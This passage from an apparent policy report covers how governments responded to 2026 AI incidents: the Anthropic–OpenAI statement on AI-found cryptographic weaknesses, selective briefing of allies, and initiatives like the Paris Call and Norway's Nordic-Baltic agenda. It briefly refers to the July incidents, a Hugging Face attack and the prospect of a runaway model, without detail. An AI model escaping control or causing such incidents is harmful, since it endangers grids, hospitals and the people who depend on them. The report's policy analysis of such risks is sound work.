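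On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms or explain their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

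Britain learned more than the public did because the United States briefed it. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the British cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Three days before the companies' announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards.

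An attentive CERT in A could have read that advice on 2 December and guessed that something had changed. On 5 December it would have learned why, but not which of its own systems were exposed. A country that does not know which algorithm is involved cannot start by replacing it in the systems that matter most, such as those that control substations. It has to treat every system as urgent, and in practice may fail to prioritize any of them.

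The companies had a good reason for secrecy. Replacing cryptography across a country takes years, and naming the weak algorithm would show attackers where to look in the meantime. The case for telling Britain but not A is weaker in principle but understandable, because each additional government makes a leak more likely and the United States has shared secrets with Britain for decades.

Even without being told, A, B and C can list the cryptography used in their shared grid, payment and hospital systems, replace it first where stolen data would remain sensitive for decades, and require the newer standards in every new contract. They can also ask Washington or London for a joint briefing, through whichever of the three has the best relationship. That state might have to promise not to pass on what it hears, so it should try to get permission in advance to tell its neighbours at least which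 systems to replace first, even if it can't tell them why.

### The political response

The incidents made governments more interested in cross-border agreements. In September, Finland and Norway called for control of frontier models. At a leaders' meeting on 28 October, Singapore proposed a voluntary pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents and near misses. On 9 November, ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Norway plans to make frontier AI safety its top priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027.

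| Initiative | Is it regional? | What it commits anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish and Norwegian call, September | It comes from two neighbours but concerns models that companies build elsewhere | Nothing |
| Singapore's pilot, 28 October | No | Nothing, because taking part would be voluntary |
| Paris Call, 9 November | No | Signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents, without a deadline |
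| Norway's plan for 2027 | Yes | Norway intends to make it the first priority; the other members have no new duties |

The Finnish and Norwegian call is about controlling models at their source. Neither country has a frontier developer, so they can only try to persuade countries that do. The call may still help in an emergency, when officials from the two governments will need to talk to each other. In agreeing on a public position, the governments have probably also worked out which of their officials deal with the subject.

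Singapore's proposal addresses a more practical gap, because it covers near misses, which California's law and the AI Act mostly leave out. A pilot is also a sensible way to find out whether near-miss reports are useful. However, it may attract only careful companies and open governments, and so collect the most reports from the places with the fewest hidden problems. Singapore made the proposal outside ASEAN, but it chairs ASEAN in 2027, hosts the regional CERT and has its own AI safety institute. It could invite its neighbours to join the pilot without waiting for all eleven members to agree to a new body.

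The Paris Call is useful because OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers at the centre of the July incidents, signed it and promised to share alerts. But The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Models from Google and Meta were involved in other incidents. Signatories promise outside testing only "where appropriate". The text sets no common limits on risk and no deadlines, so a company could share an alert three weeks after an attack and still claim to have kept its promise.

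Even a strict deadline for alerts would have made little difference to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI could not report something it had not noticed. Countries can alert each other quickly only if companies detect attacks soon after they begin. If the next developer detects an attack within an hour, however, sending the alert the same day will matter a great deal.

Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, is also pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, on the grounds that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack are often international and likely to recur. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, call on the Union to build the capacity to check what developers say about their models, since the most demanding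 duties rest on the companies' own declarations. This seems right, because in July even an honest declaration by OpenAI's managers would have left out the message board. The letter also supports Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

The United States and China plan a direct line for AI incidents. The line would help other countries only if one of the two shared what it learned.

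Norway's plan is the most relevant to a group of neighbours, although it is still only an agenda. Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation brings together ministers from small, fairly rich countries that are used to working together. Undersea cables carry electricity between Finland and Estonia and between Sweden and Lithuania, so a grid failure could affect several of these countries at once. Most of the region is in the European Union, but Norway and Iceland are not. If the AI Office warned EU members about a runaway model, someone would have to decide whether Finland could share the warning with Norway.

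Digital ministers can settle that question during Norway's year as chair, but they do not run power grids, hospitals or armies. ASEAN's AI Safety Network has the same limitation. Norway could invite energy and civil protection officials to at least one meeting and ask each country to name a contact point with authority to send an unconfirmed warning. It could then test whether the contact points respond by calling them all on a Saturday night.
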